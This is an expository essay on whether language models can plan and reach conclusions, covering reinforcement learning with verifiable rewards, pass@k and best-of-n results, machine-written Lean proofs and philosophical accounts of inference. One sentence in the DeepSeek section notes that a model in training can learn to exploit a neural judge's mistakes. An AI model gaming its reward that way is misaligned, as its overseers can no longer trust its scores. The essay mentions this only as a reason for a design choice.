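Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, has long argued that language models cannot plan reliably. In a 2024 position paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, he and his colleagues proposed having a model suggest plans and separate programs check them. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that models showed some promise with short plans but often failed with long ones, and that even their successful plans could be inefficient.

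Reasoning models weakened part of the case that language models can't plan. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks. The model solved 97.8 percent of the problems. When the researchers replaced the names of the actions and facts with unrelated words, it solved 52.8 percent of the otherwise identical problems. On larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, it solved about 24 percent.

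Later models narrowed the gap further. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with LAMA, a strong conventional planning program. GPT-5 solved about as many of the standard problems as LAMA. All three language models did worse when the names in the problems were disguised, but the drop was smaller than in earlier tests. Huang and colleagues did not test commercial models of this kind, and they acknowledge that larger models may have structural abilities that theirs lacked.

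The effect of renaming actions is hard to reconcile with the idea that a language model only lists and ranks possible plans. A conventional planner treats "pick up" as an arbitrary label and would search the same way if the action were called "attack". A search guided by learned associations could get worse when the words change, but those associations would then account for much of the planning.

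## Trying many answers and keeping or rewarding the best

A language model can give a different answer each time it runs, so a program can collect many answers to one question and compare them. Developers do this when they train reasoning models, and sometimes when they use them. Of current AI methods, these come closest to what premises 1 and 2 describe.

### Rewarding the better answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on questions whose answers a program can check. For a math problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one, and for a coding problem, it runs the model's code on test cases.

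*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero this way. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded answers that were correct and that followed the required format. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge these answers, because a model in training can learn to exploit that network's mistakes.

The training program compares each answer with the others in its group:

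score = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model writes four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards typically lie from the mean, is about 0.433. The correct answer scores 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer scores −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) points out that these figures depend partly on a convention. Some programs divide by three instead of four when they compute the standard deviation, which changes the scores to +1.5 and −0.5.

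The program then uses gradient descent to make the tokens of the correct answer more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable, in proportion to the scores. The scores depend on how many of the four answers are correct:

| Correct answers out of four | Score of a correct answer | Score of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
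| 4 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare correct answer, and a question that the model always or never answers correctly has no effect. *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates* (2026) mentions a variant that omits the division because dividing introduces a bias. In the example, that variant would give scores of +0.75 and −0.25.

This procedure generates options and scores them, so premise 1 is true of it. Premise 2 is false of it, because the program discards all four answers, including the best, and keeps the adjusted weights.

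R1-Zero wrote 512 answers in each of 10,400 training steps, about 5.3 million in total. Its average score for a single attempt at the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. During those attempts, it had no checker and no other answers to compare. Comparing answers during training had produced a model that can write one chain of thought and give one answer.

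DeepSeek also used a simpler kind of selection to make R1, the more polished version of the model. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a partly trained model generated candidate answers, and DeepSeek kept the best ones and mixed them with other material to make about 800,000 training examples.

### The chance of at least one success

Comparing answers while a model is in use can help even if the model is usually wrong. If each attempt at a problem has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. So the chance of at least one success is

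1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of getting at least one correct answer is about 40 percent in ten attempts and 92 percent in 50. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

The formula applies to one problem at a time. A model that averages 5 percent on a test might have a 5 percent chance of solving each problem, or it might always solve one problem in twenty and never solve the rest. In the second case, the model would still solve only 5 percent of the problems with 50 attempts at each.

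Even in the first case, 92 percent is only the chance that at least one of the 50 answers is correct. On average, 2.5 of them are, so a program that picks one at random is right 5 percent of the time, the same as with a single attempt. Extra attempts help only if there is a way to recognise a correct answer.

### Votes and verifiers

In a majority vote, the program collects many answers and returns the most common one, so it needs no separate judge. Voting raised R1-Zero's score on the AIME from 77.9 to 86.7 percent.

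Voting works when the wrong answers are spread out enough that none is as common as the correct one. If a model gives the correct answer 30 percent of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10 percent of the time, a large vote will almost always pick the correct one. But if one wrong answer comes up 40 percent of the time and the correct one still 30 percent, a larger vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The vote ranks the options only by how often the model produced them.

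An outer program that generates fifty answers and returns the highest-scoring one is using a method called best-of-n. Premises 1 and 2 both apply to this program. A verifier scores the answers, and it can be a set of software tests, a program that checks formal proofs or another trained network.

A verifier that makes mistakes limits what best-of-n can achieve. Suppose that, in the example with 50 attempts, it accepts every correct answer but also one wrong answer in twenty. It will accept about 2.5 correct answers and 2.4 wrong ones, so picking one of them at random will give a correct answer only about half the time. More attempts would not solve this, because the verifier would accept more correct and wrong answers in the same proportion. Best-of-n is therefore most useful for computer code and formal proofs, which a program can check, and less useful for questions such as whether an essay's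 argument is convincing.

### Search trees and evolving programs

A program can also compare partial solutions, as a chess engine does with lines of play. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes methods of this kind, such as Tree of Thoughts. The language model proposes several next steps and rates the results, while a conventional search algorithm decides which branch to extend. In Countdown, the number puzzle from the experiments on evolution strategies, four starting numbers allow 24 first steps (six pairs of numbers times four operations) and 1,152 complete sequences of three steps. A model that proposes only five promising steps each time leaves most of those sequences unexplored.

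Premises 1 and 2 are largely true of such a system, though the language model provides both the options and the ratings. Aghzal and colleagues note that language models can also judge plans by standards that are hard to write as a formula, such as style or human preference. A hand-written evaluation function could not do this.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies the same idea to whole programs. A person supplies a starting program and a test that scores each version of it. Language models read some of the earlier versions and propose changes. The system runs and scores each new version, then keeps the promising ones for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969 needs when applied twice.

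AlphaEvolve's changes come from models that have learned a great deal about programming and can read the code they are changing. This differs from biological evolution, which the name suggests, where mutations occur without regard to whether they will help. The scores determine which versions are kept, and the models write the next version.

### Search written out as text

A language model can also try several options within a single chain of thought, without an outer program. Gandhi and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to do this from written records of searches. One example task is to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. A clean solution has three steps: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80, and 98 − 80 = 18. The search record contains 30 operations, with several returns to earlier branches, before it reaches a different solution: 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12, and 30 − 12 = 18.

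Two small language models each trained from scratch on 500,000 Countdown problems. One learned from clean solutions, and the other from searches that used 12 simple strategies and succeeded only 57 percent of the time. On new sets of numbers, the model trained on clean solutions solved 25.73 percent of the problems, compared with 51.27 percent for the model trained on searches. Seeing dead ends and recoveries helped more than seeing nearly twice as many correct solutions.

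The second model was slightly less accurate than the average of the programs it had learned from, but its job was harder because it had to do the arithmetic and keep track of the remaining numbers in its own text. The programs did both automatically, and their arithmetic was exact. The model made about two arithmetic errors per search.

Gandhi and colleagues then trained the model further on its own attempts, rewarding success. It then solved about 36 percent of a set of training problems that the original searches had failed to solve, and about 4 percent of a set that none of the 12 strategies could solve. So it was doing more than replaying searches from its training data.

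Premise 1 is partly true of the text this model writes, which does list options. But the text contains no scores, because Gandhi and colleagues deliberately left out the numbers that the original programs used to choose a branch. The model had to learn which branch to try next. The search also ends when a result equals the target, even if another route would have been better. The last line is a check that 18 equals 18, which is closer to completing a proof than to picking the top item on a list.

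DeepSeek did not give R1-Zero any records of searches. As training with rewards went on, its answers grew longer and increasingly included checks and alternative approaches. At one point, it began using "wait" much more often when going back over earlier steps. DeepSeek presents this as a strategy the model developed by itself.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) cite several studies suggesting that such reflective behaviour was already present before reinforcement learning. They also found long, reflective solutions to some of the hardest AIME problems among thousands of answers from a model without this training. Reinforcement learning may have made existing behaviour more common. A model may also have already chosen its answer when it writes out alternatives and rejects them.

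### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Yue and colleagues asked the same question about problem-solving in general. They compared models before reinforcement learning, called base models, with the trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, one base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

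"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, without giving it new ones. In one experiment, the success rate for a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent during training, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. The base model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that the trained model could. In a check of only two problems, the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions.

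Training can increase the share of problems a model solves on one attempt while reducing the share it solves within many attempts. Suppose strategy A solves three problems out of four and strategy B solves only the fourth. A model that uses each strategy half the time solves 50 percent of the problems on one attempt and 99.9 percent within ten. If training makes it use A 90 percent of the time, it solves 70 percent on one attempt but only about 91 percent within ten, because it rarely tries B.

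*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves a general version of this trade-off. Once strategies specialise, any update that raises the average score on a single attempt must make the model worse at at least one problem. But the proof treats training as a shift among a fixed set of strategies, so it cannot show whether training ever adds a new one.

### Guesses and token limits

One objection to the results of Yue and colleagues is that base models may be guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 64 percent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

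*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct. By that measure, a model with 32 billion weights trained with reinforcement learning beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated that the base model might be guessing. They read its solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found at least one correct chain of thought for five of the six clear cases. Six problems are too few to settle the matter, but the researchers also found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

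*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) questions whether the base models overtook the trained ones. Yang tested nine publicly available trained models against their base models, using token limits from earlier research. Only one pair met the statistical standard for a real crossover. It did so narrowly, and no longer met it after a correction for the number of comparisons. The results also depended heavily on the token limit. Base models more often ran out of tokens before finishing, which counted as a failure. For one pair, the crossover was absent at a limit of 8,000 tokens, uncertain at 16,000 and statistically supported at 32,000.

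Yang then tested four trained models on 1,060 competition problems, using the highest of these limits. The table gives the difference in percentage points between each trained model and its base model.

| Trained model | Weights | One attempt | 128 attempts | Supported crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
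| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

The crossover therefore happens in some models but not all. In all four pairs, the base model gained more from extra attempts than the trained model did, by between 3.8 and 13.5 points. The trained models could already do in one attempt part of what their base models needed many attempts to do. They were right in 68 to 80 percent of single attempts, so even with a perfect checker, more attempts could add at most 20 to 32 points.

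*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a version of Qwen3 with 14 billion weights. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score with one attempt by 2.1 points but lowered its score with 64 attempts from 66.7 to 63.3 percent, a drop equivalent to one problem in a set of 30. The paper's conclusion that reinforcement learning does not expand what a model can do is too strong for one small experiment.

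### Problems that training makes harder

Reinforcement learning can also have very different effects on problems that started out equally difficult. Yang describes two AIME problems, each of which a base model solved in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one problem in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

Most hard problems became easier, but about 2 to 3 percent of the problems the base model had solved became practically impossible. The trained model kept giving the same wrong answer to each of these, often the one the base model had given most frequently. These few problems accounted for all the loss when the models had many attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt falls from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts falls from 92 to 2.5 percent.

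*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) cites evidence that rewarding correct answers makes a model's answers less varied, while penalising wrong ones preserves their variety. So the loss of variety may depend on the training method. In another experiment, Yang trained several versions of one small model and gave each up to 4,096 attempts at 3,000 new problems. All four versions trained with group-relative rewards fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts. A version trained to imitate example answers stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

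### When training does extend a model's reach

Training by reward is difficult on the hardest problems because if every answer in a group is wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A model with a 1 percent chance of success on each try would get all 16 answers wrong about 85 percent of the time if it tried 16 times.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to overcome this with three rounds of training. In each round, they chose about 20 problems near the limit of what a model could solve, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions, and then used ordinary reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. The worked solutions brought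 in information from outside the model, so the result does not contradict Yue and colleagues, who also found that a model could surpass its base model by learning from a stronger one.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) provides better evidence that rewards alone can extend what a model can do. Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The first stage of training used problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning never increased the share of these problems that a model solved within 128 attempts, though it made single attempts more reliable. But when they used rewards on problems with 11 to 14 operations, the models solved more of those and more problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved.

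The models could already do the individual operations and learned to combine more of them. In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues wrote the problems around a different subject. Reinforcement learning carried the skill over to the new subject if simple examples about that subject made up at least 1 percent of the earlier training data, but not if they made up 0.1 percent or less.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities depends on the base model. If the model already produces full solutions occasionally, reinforcement learning can make them more common. If it has the component skills but rarely combines them, or lacks the skills altogether, it needs different kinds of help. This view fits the evidence better than a general claim either way. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that long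 reinforcement learning extended one model's abilities on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar problems, but the gains levelled off on others.

The dispute also depends on what "new" means. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a new ability as solving a problem that the base model could not solve with any number of attempts. But softmax gives every token some probability, so a base model that samples from all its tokens could eventually write any text of limited length. Taken literally, the definition would count almost no written solution as new, even one that the base model would produce once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. The definition is only useful with a realistic limit on attempts, such as 256 or 4,096.

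### Where the options come from

Yue and colleagues similarly say that random tokens would also produce a correct solution eventually. A base model that writes a correct solution once in 128 attempts has already avoided nearly all possible texts, which leaves only a small part of the search to a checker that examines the 128 answers.

So premises 1 and 2 can both be true of a best-of-n system without explaining most of its ability. The same checker would be useless if the generator produced random text. Even if Yue and colleagues are right that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more common, the network had already learned to produce those solutions, mostly by predicting text.

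When a model gives 50 widely varying answers to the same question and only a few are correct, a sceptic could reasonably say that the model has not reached a conclusion, and that the system settles on one only when the checker picks it. This is less convincing for the AIME problem that ProRL solved in 105 of 128 attempts, because most of its separate chains of thought led to the same correct answer without a checker.

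## What it takes to reach a conclusion

When 105 of a model's 128 attempts lead to the same answer, whether it has concluded anything depends on what "conclude" means. Premise 3 distinguishes reaching a conclusion from selecting the highest-scoring option, but it doesn't define what else reaching a conclusion involves.

A conclusion can be a product, meaning a statement supported by premises, which anyone can check. The last line of a textbook proof is a conclusion even when no one is reading it. Concluding can also be an act, in which someone comes to hold a statement because of her reasons for it. A detective who works out who stole a painting has reached a conclusion in this sense even if she never tells anyone.

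Producing a valid argument and reaching a conclusion can each happen without the other. A monkey at a typewriter might type a valid proof by chance, but it would not have concluded anything. A student who gets a sign wrong halfway through a calculation still reaches a conclusion, though her working doesn't support it.

### Proofs written by machines

Mathematics is a good place to test whether an AI system can reach a conclusion, because a computer can check a proof regardless of who or what wrote it. The checker in Lean, a programming language for this purpose, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier steps. An author can skip a step by writing the keyword "sorry", which leaves a visible gap.

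In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten came with Lean proofs with no "sorry", the keyword that stands in for a missing proof.

OpenAI's October release was much larger and less thoroughly checked. It contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, from an evaluation in which an unreleased model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and corrected 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one verified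 in Lean.

By late November, about 42 percent of the main results had Lean versions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

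When the proof checker Lean accepts a model's proof, the model has produced a conclusion that its premises support. The proof is valid despite the model's failures on thousands of other problems, and it would still be valid if the model had discarded many attempts before finding it.

Lean does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone tries to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines a prime as any odd number. Lean will accept the easy proof that 4 = 1 + 3, 6 = 1 + 5 and so on, because every step is valid, even though it doesn't prove Goldbach's conjecture.

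The mismatch is milder in OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof differs from the one in the accompanying paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In late October, OpenAI also announced a result about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, but withheld the 1,147-page proof. Until outsiders can read the proof, they have only OpenAI's word that it reaches a conclusion.

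Some manuscripts are public but very hard to follow. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) quotes a mathematician who said one of them would have gone "straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor. If Lean accepts a proof that nobody understands, a mathematician can still conclude that the theorem is true because she trusts Lean. No person believes the theorem because of the steps in the proof, though the model might.

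A defender of the argument therefore has to mean the act, since machines already produce the product. Philosophers disagree about what the act requires.

### The taking condition

Someone who remembers that it rained last night may infer that the ground is wet. The same memory may make her think of an aunt who once gave her an umbrella, but that thought isn't a conclusion. In *What Is Inference?* (2014), the philosopher Paul Boghossian explains the difference with what he calls the taking condition. A thinker infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that.

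A machine would therefore need to start from beliefs, treat some of them as support for another, and form the new belief because it treats them that way. Writing the word "therefore" is not enough. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that, on accounts like this, language models cannot reason if they have no beliefs. The same would be true of a chess program or a proof checker.

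Lewis Carroll's short dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) shows why the taking condition is hard to spell out. Achilles and the Tortoise discuss three statements:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks him to accept another premise, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then needs D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles can keep adding premises like this forever without the Tortoise accepting Z.

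The usual lesson is that a rule for drawing conclusions cannot just be another premise. At some point, the thinker has to move from the premises to the conclusion. In the proof assistant Lean, for example, the rules are part of the program that checks proofs. Adding a description of those rules to the axioms would achieve nothing if the program had no rules for using the description.

Carroll's regress is awkward for Boghossian because, if taking the premises to support the conclusion means believing that they do, that belief looks like Carroll's premise C. According to *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026), Boghossian denies that taking requires thoughts about one's own thoughts, and has suggested that a thinker may grasp the support by a kind of intellectual intuition. This may avoid the regress, but it gives no obvious way to test whether a machine grasps the support.

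The regress also weakens the complaint that machines apply rules without first accepting that the rules are valid, because at some point people have to apply rules that way too. This does not show that applying a rule is enough to reach a conclusion. A vending machine follows a rule when it dispenses a chocolate bar for a coin, but nobody thinks it has inferred anything.

### Rules built into the system

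Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions* (2018), argue that the taking condition fits only the more sophisticated inferences. The basic kind, which they call a bare inferential transition, can be fast and unconscious. It has three requirements:

- The states at the start and end have parts arranged much like the words in a sentence.
- A rule built into the system leads from one state to the other because of how the parts are arranged, whatever they are about.
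- No other factor causes the transition.

A system with the rule "from P, and if P then Q, move to Q" would handle statements about chairs and statements about taxes in the same way. It could still often fail to follow the rule, just as a person who knows how to add can make mistakes.

The Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program from the 1950s, is a strong candidate for this kind of inference because its formulas have parts and its rules depend only on how those parts are arranged. On this account, the program itself may be inferring as it lists possible steps.

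The evidence about language models is mixed. Gottlieb and colleagues cite research suggesting that transformers lack some features of sentence-like thought, such as variables that can stand for anything. Millière and Buckner describe evidence against this from an experiment in which researchers trained a transformer on small programs such as "a = 7, b = a, c = b" and asked it for the value of a variable. The transformer relied on shallow shortcuts at first, but later learned to follow the chain whatever the names and values were. The researchers confirmed that it was using this method by changing its activations.

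That transformer learned only one formal task. Models trained on ordinary text seem to develop a general method for syllogisms, but what they have learned about the world can override it. "All birds can fly, penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" is a valid argument with a false premise, and a model may judge it invalid because it has learned that penguins can't fly. Millière and Buckner note that people make this kind of mistake too.

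### Similarity instead of rules

Cameron Buckner argued in earlier work that inference needs neither sentences nor formal rules, because infants and animals without language seem to infer. His example is a group of lions that don't usually hunt giraffes, which can kill with a kick. The lions have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. A lioness judges whether the giraffe in front of her is stuck in this way, and acts on that judgement. Gottlieb and colleagues say that even if the sand is slightly too shallow and she gets kicked, she has still made an inference, though a bad one.

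To infer in this sense, a language model needs general procedures that respond to the structure of a situation, not just memorised inputs and outputs. The chess network that solved thousands of puzzles it had never seen probably meets this standard, as do current language models on many tasks. But Buckner's account is mainly about choosing actions, so extending it to beliefs requires further argument.

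The account also gives little support to premise 3. Judging which earlier situations are most like the present one is a comparison, so comparing options would not rule out inferring.

### Settling a question

Other philosophers describe concluding as settling a question. In *The Wrong Kind of Reason* (2005), Pamela Hieronymi describes reasons as considerations that bear on a question, and says that a person who settles whether something is true thereby believes the answer. In *Inquiry and Belief* (2019), Jane Friedman adds that someone who has settled a question should no longer be inquiring into it.

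A medical example gives premise 3 better support. A doctor may prescribe an antibiotic for the most likely infection while she waits for a laboratory result. She has selected the best option but hasn't yet concluded what is wrong with the patient. So people can select without concluding, although this doesn't show that selecting is never a way of concluding.

To reach conclusions, a machine would need to be able to leave a question open. It would have to close the question because of the considerations that bear on it, and then rely on the answer in later steps. Alpha-beta pruning does something like this on a small scale, because the program stops examining a move once nothing further it could find there would change its decision. AlphaZero stops searching when its time runs out, whether or not it has found the best move. Experiments are needed to determine whether, and when, language models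 settle on answers.

### Stoljar and Zhang's argument from rationality

Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang, in *Why ChatGPT Doesn't Think* (2024), argue that language models do not think at all:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.

Therefore, language models do not think.

The argument is valid, because anything that thought would have to be both rational and not rational. Stoljar and Zhang call a thinker rational if most of its inferences are correct. They call an inference correct if its premises entail its conclusion or are at least evidence for it.

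They support the first premise by arguing that if something never responds correctly to its evidence, it is better to assume that it isn't a thinker than that it is a completely irrational one. They mean this as a rough generalisation that allows for ordinary human errors.

The second premise depends on what evidence a language model has. Suppose someone asks what colour bananas are. Stoljar and Zhang think the model can only start from facts about words, such as how often "yellow" follows "bananas are". To conclude that bananas are yellow, it would have to draw a conclusion about fruit from a premise about words, which they consider a bad inference. If its conclusion were also about words, the inference might be correct, but then the model would be thinking only about words.

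This premise is doubtful. People write that bananas are yellow largely because bananas are yellow, so what they write is evidence about bananas. Someone who has never seen snow can learn about it from books. To learn about bananas from text, the model would have to represent bananas as well as the word "bananas". Millière and Buckner cite an argument that training on human preferences can produce such representations, because it favours internal states that help make answers factually accurate.

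Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first premise instead. A mathematics teacher who marks an inference wrong does not deny that the student made one. Making inferences is a form of thinking, so a system that makes bad inferences is still thinking.

Stoljar and Zhang could agree with all of this and still say that a system that goes wrong at every step is not making inferences at all. To refute them, Gottlieb and colleagues need a possible system that makes inferences and always gets them wrong. They suggest a system with a bad rule built in, such as one that goes from "if it rained, the ground is wet" and "the ground is wet" to "it rained". But wet ground is some evidence of rain, so this inference may be correct by Stoljar and Zhang's standard. A rule that went from every statement to its opposite would be a better example. But Millière and Buckner understand bare inferential transitions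 as requiring rules aimed at preserving truth, and on that view even this example would not count.

### Whether models only associate

Gottlieb and colleagues do not think that language models infer. In their view, if models think at all, they probably only associate ideas, as a person does when the thought of Paris brings France to mind. Associative thinking is neither rational nor irrational, because it does not respond to reasons. For example, someone who once got sick from eating a certain kind of fish may still feel ill when she smells it, even if she knows that the one she ate was poisoned and that others are safe.

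Their test is how a mental transition can be changed. An association weakens when one thing repeatedly appears without the other, which psychologists call extinction. It also changes when something good or bad follows, which is called counterconditioning. An inference changes when the thinker gets a reason to change it. They apply the test to four ways of changing a model's behaviour:

- **More training on text.** If a model has only ever seen "sleep" followed by "furiously", training it on Wikipedia will gradually break the link. They classify this as extinction.
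- **Training on human ratings.** A model that tells users "that's a stupid question" stops after enough low ratings. They classify this as counterconditioning.
- **Changing a setting such as temperature.** This affects all the model's output without targeting any particular transition, so they compare it to stimulating a brain with electrodes.
- **Telling the model something in a conversation.** This looks most like giving it a reason.

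Gottlieb and colleagues admit that one case is difficult. If a model reads that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, it can work out that 4 goes with 9, which doesn't look like association. But they think that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights, which stay fixed during a conversation. On their view, nothing a user says can become one of the model's beliefs, and something the model doesn't believe can't be its reason for anything.

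This argument's standard for belief is too strict. A person with severe amnesia can follow an argument and draw its conclusion without forming a lasting memory. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count momentary judgements as thoughts, and a model's activations, which change with every prompt, could hold such judgements.

The test also gives the wrong result for the transformer that learned to follow variables. Further training could change its method, and Gottlieb and colleagues would call that change extinction or counterconditioning. But the method works for any names and values, which usually distinguishes a rule from an association.

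### Reasoning as statistical inference

In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) argues that researchers should call what language models do "inference" in the statistical sense, generalising from sample data, instead of "reasoning". Højer describes a model as a Markov kernel, a function whose next-token probabilities depend only on its input text.

Højer proposes two ways to measure how logical such a function is. The first is how much the probabilities change when someone rewrites the text without affecting its logic, for example by changing a name. If "yes" falls from 90 to 84 percent and "no" rises from 10 to 16, the change is 0.06. A perfectly consistent model would score 0. The second is how much probability the model gives to a conclusion that follows by a valid rule. If a model gives "off" a probability of 97 percent after "If it rains, the match is off. It is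 raining. So the match is", it falls 0.03 short of certainty.

Training does not guarantee good results on either measure. Højer concludes that any logic in a model's output reflects regularities in its training data, and that language models do not reason logically and systematically.

The Markov description does not establish this, because it also fits a conventional theorem prover, whose memory at one moment determines what it does next. The lack of a guarantee is a real weakness, and one reason mathematicians want Lean versions of OpenAI's proofs, but people have no such guarantee either. Højer also says that good results would only show that the model's probabilities are stable, so it's hard to see what experiment could count as evidence of reasoning.

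Calling a model's work "statistical inference", as proposed, does not rule out that the model reaches conclusions, because a statistician who generalises from a sample goes from evidence to a conclusion.

### The right ruling for the wrong reasons

A valid proof establishes its theorem however the author found it, but in court, how a judge reaches a decision also matters. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) imagines a creature that predicts a human judge's rulings word for word from patterns in other texts. If the creature rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, its judgment will contain the legal reasons a human judge would have given. But it reached that ruling because certain characters tend to follow others, which is not a reason for Tom to pay.

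Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that AI judges would have the same defect even if they never made a mistake, because they also decide by correlation. Market forecasts are different, since nobody expects an economist's prediction to rest on legal or moral reasons.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh thinks that persuasive written reasons are enough. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that onlookers could find good reasons for a ruling that a court based on the positions of the planets, and the person subject to the ruling would still be entitled to reject it. Often several rulings would be defensible, and one of them is right partly because the court reached it by considering reasons.

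Another objection is that a human judge's neurons do not consider legal reasons either. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that neurons should be compared with the electrical activity in a computer's circuits, and a judge's reasoning with the computer's statistical processing. But this answer assumes that correlation is the best high-level description of what a trained network does. The imaginary creature uses only correlations because Ebrahimi Afrouzi stipulates it, whereas a network trained to predict rulings might learn to apply a legal rule because doing so predicts them well.

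The standard for a proper legal basis is also low, since a judge who applies rules mechanically would meet it. A simple program with built-in tax rules might meet it too, even if a far more capable language model did not.

### Replies to debunking arguments

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines arguments that use a model's training or inner workings to explain away its apparent mental abilities. According to some of these arguments, next-token prediction already explains the output, so there is no need to mention reasoning. According to others, the system lacks something that the ability requires, such as a body or experience of communicating with people.

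A superfluity argument works only if an explanation that leaves out reasoning competes with one that includes it, and is the better of the two. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt both conditions. An account of what happens in a person's brain does not usually replace an account of her reasons. And predicting the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can itself be a logic problem, so training on prediction includes training on logic.

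Another objection to explaining a model's answers as next-token prediction is that the explanation fits right and wrong answers equally well, so it cannot predict which problems the model will solve. The hypothesis that the model has learned a general rule does predict this, and researchers can test it on new problems.

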